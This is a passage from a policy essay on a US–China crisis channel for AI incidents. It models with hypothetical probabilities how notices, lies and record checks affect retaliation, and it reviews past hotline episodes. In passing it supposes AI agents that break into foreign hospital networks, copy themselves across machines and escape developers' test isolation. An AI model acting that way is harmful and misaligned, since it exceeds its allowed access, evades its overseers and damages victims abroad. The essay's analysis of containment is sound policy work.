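The channel would stop working if A lied too often. If A sent false notices after more than about 63% of its attacks, B would receive more than 38 false notices, and these would outnumber the true ones. B would then ignore all notices and retaliate every time, as it did before.

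Nothing in the channel itself keeps A below that limit. If B believes notices, A gains by sending one every time it attacks a hospital. But if A always did this, B would be 61% sure it was under attack when it received a notice. Notices would then be worthless, and A could not explain a real accident. For the channel to keep working, something has to make lying harder than telling the truth.

Evidence can help B tell a real accident from an attack that A reports as one. Suppose B asks for the agent's records after each notice and compares them with its own. After a real accident, A's records match B's in 90% of cases. After a false notice, A can fake a match only 20% of the time. If the records match, the chance that the incident was an attack falls to about 10%. If they don't, it rises to 79%. With this check, B makes only about nine mistakes in 100 cases. Even if A lied after every attack,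 a notice with matching records would leave the chance of an attack at 26%, so B could still safely hold back. In this example, B gains more from being able to check A's story than from A's honesty.

| | Chance of attack after a notice | Chance of attack after silence | B's mistakes in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No channel** | No notices | 60% | 40 |
| **A lies after 30% of attacks** | 32% | 95% | 20 |
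| **A lies after 70% of attacks** | 53% | 90% | 40 |
| **A lies after 30% of attacks but reports only half its accidents in time** | 47% | 68% | 38 |
| **A lies after 30% of attacks and B checks its records** | 10% if they match, 79% if not | 95% | 9 |

Checking takes time, so the first notice only has to persuade B to wait a few days for the records. It need not convince B that A is innocent. That is one reason to send it early, before A has all the facts, and to promise a second message at a definite time.

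The fourth row of the table shows how much the channel depends on companies reporting quickly. If A's government learns of only half its accidents in time to report them, the channel is hardly better than none, even though A lies no more than before. Slow reporting can even do harm. Suppose relations are calmer, and B thinks an attack is only 40% likely. Without a channel, B would not retaliate. If B believes that A reports 95% of accidents, silence raises B's estimate to 90%, and it does retaliate. But if A hears of only half its accidents in time, B would retaliate for 30 accidents in every 100 cases, instead of none. So each government should tell the other how quickly its companies report, even if the answer is embarrassing.

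A tense crisis makes a notice less persuasive. If B already thinks an attack is 80% likely, the same notice lowers its estimate only to 56%, and B retaliates anyway. Notices alone no longer prevent retaliation once B's first estimate is above 76%, but matching records would raise that limit to about 93%.

Reputation is the other protection against lying. If B catches A in a lie and ignores A's notices from then on, A will face retaliation for nearly every accident. A country that expects many accidents, because its companies run many agents abroad, therefore has more reason to protect its reputation. A government planning one large attack may not care. B also has to catch the lie, which is hard if it can't check the records.

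### The collision of 2001

The United States and China have had emergency lines since 1998, when they set up a direct telephone link between their presidents. The link was of little help after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea on 1 April 2001, about 110 kilometres from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

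The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, spent much of the first day trying to reach Chinese officials. A senior Chinese diplomat met him after about 12 hours. Each government blamed the other's pilot. The crisis ended only when Prueher delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for entering Chinese airspace to land.

Chinese officials probably had nothing to say in those first hours, because China's leaders had not yet agreed on what had happened or what they wanted. In China's system, an official who speaks before the leadership has decided takes a serious personal risk. A better telephone would not have solved this, but it might have helped if a Chinese official had already had permission to tell the Americans that the crew were alive and that more news would follow. The staff of an AI channel will need similar standing permission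 to send a first message without asking anyone.

### The balloon of 2023

In late January 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted into American airspace over Alaska and later crossed much of the country. American diplomats asked the Chinese embassy about it on 1 February. On 3 February, after the story was in the news, China replied publicly that the balloon was a civilian weather craft blown off course. The next day an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart over a secure line set up for such occasions. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

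China's explanation may have been partly true. That September, General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said the craft was a spy balloon but had gathered no intelligence over the United States, and that high winds could have carried it there. But China gave its explanation late and only after being asked, included a doubtful claim about the weather, and offered no evidence. The explanation changed few minds in Washington, as one would expect from the example.

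### Why Beijing has not always picked up

Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, complained in 2021 that when the Americans had used their lines to China, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room. China has also cut contact on purpose. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks, and contact between senior commanders did not fully recover until after the Biden–Xi meeting of November 2023. Washington considers a crisis line most valuable when relations are bad, but Beijing has often treated contact as a privilege it can withdraw to show displeasure.

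The Chinese position has some logic. Most dangerous encounters between the two armed forces happen close to China, because American ships and aircraft go there to watch. Chinese officers have argued that safety arrangements are like seat belts for a reckless driver, who will only go faster. If American crews are a little afraid of an accident, they may keep further away. From Beijing's point of view, a hotline that made these missions safer would help the United States.

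This argument is weaker for AI accidents. American companies have caused most of the known break-ins, so for now Beijing would receive warnings more often than it sent them. Beijing also gains nothing by leaving Americans unsure whether a Chinese AI agent in a hospital network is there by accident. But Chinese officials could raise the old objection again if they came to see the channel as permission for American companies to keep releasing careless agents as long as they apologise quickly.

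Contact has sometimes worked well. Milley called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack, after American intelligence suggested that Beijing was worried. Li took both calls. In October 2025 a NASA official, Alvin Drew, said that China's space agency had contacted NASA for the first time about a possible collision between their satellites. The Chinese agency told NASA to leave its satellite where it was and said it would move its own.

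The satellite case is the more encouraging one for AI. Engineers sent the message, both sides could check the orbits, and nobody had to decide who was to blame. But it is only one case, and no one had been hurt. If an American agent had shut down a Chinese hospital, the engineers would probably lose control of the conversation within hours. It would be better to have two lines, one for technical staff to use every week and another for leaders. A rule that political quarrels don't interrupt the technical line would help, though either government could still break it.

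### What a warning can change

A channel can correct a misreading, as in the hospital example, and can also help limit damage. Suppose an agent copies itself from machine to machine and doubles its numbers every six hours, multiplying by 16 in a day. A warning that lets the other country block it one day sooner leaves one-sixteenth as many machines to clean. None of the agents in the known incidents spread nearly this fast, and a day matters much less with a slow agent.

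Companies could often warn foreign victims directly, and usually should, since that is quicker than going through two governments. But a Chinese power company that received an email from an American AI developer might take it for a trick or not know whom to tell. An official message is easier to recognise as genuine, and it puts the sending government's credibility at stake.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear at present. He also thinks talking could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice that makes misreading less likely without limiting weapons. An incident channel fits that description well. It costs little and doesn't require anyone to give up models, chips or development time, which is probably why the two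 governments could accept it despite their many disagreements.

An incident channel does nothing to stop an agent from escaping, because the developer still decides how carefully to isolate a test and how closely to watch it. A duty officer hears about an escape only after the developer has noticed it.
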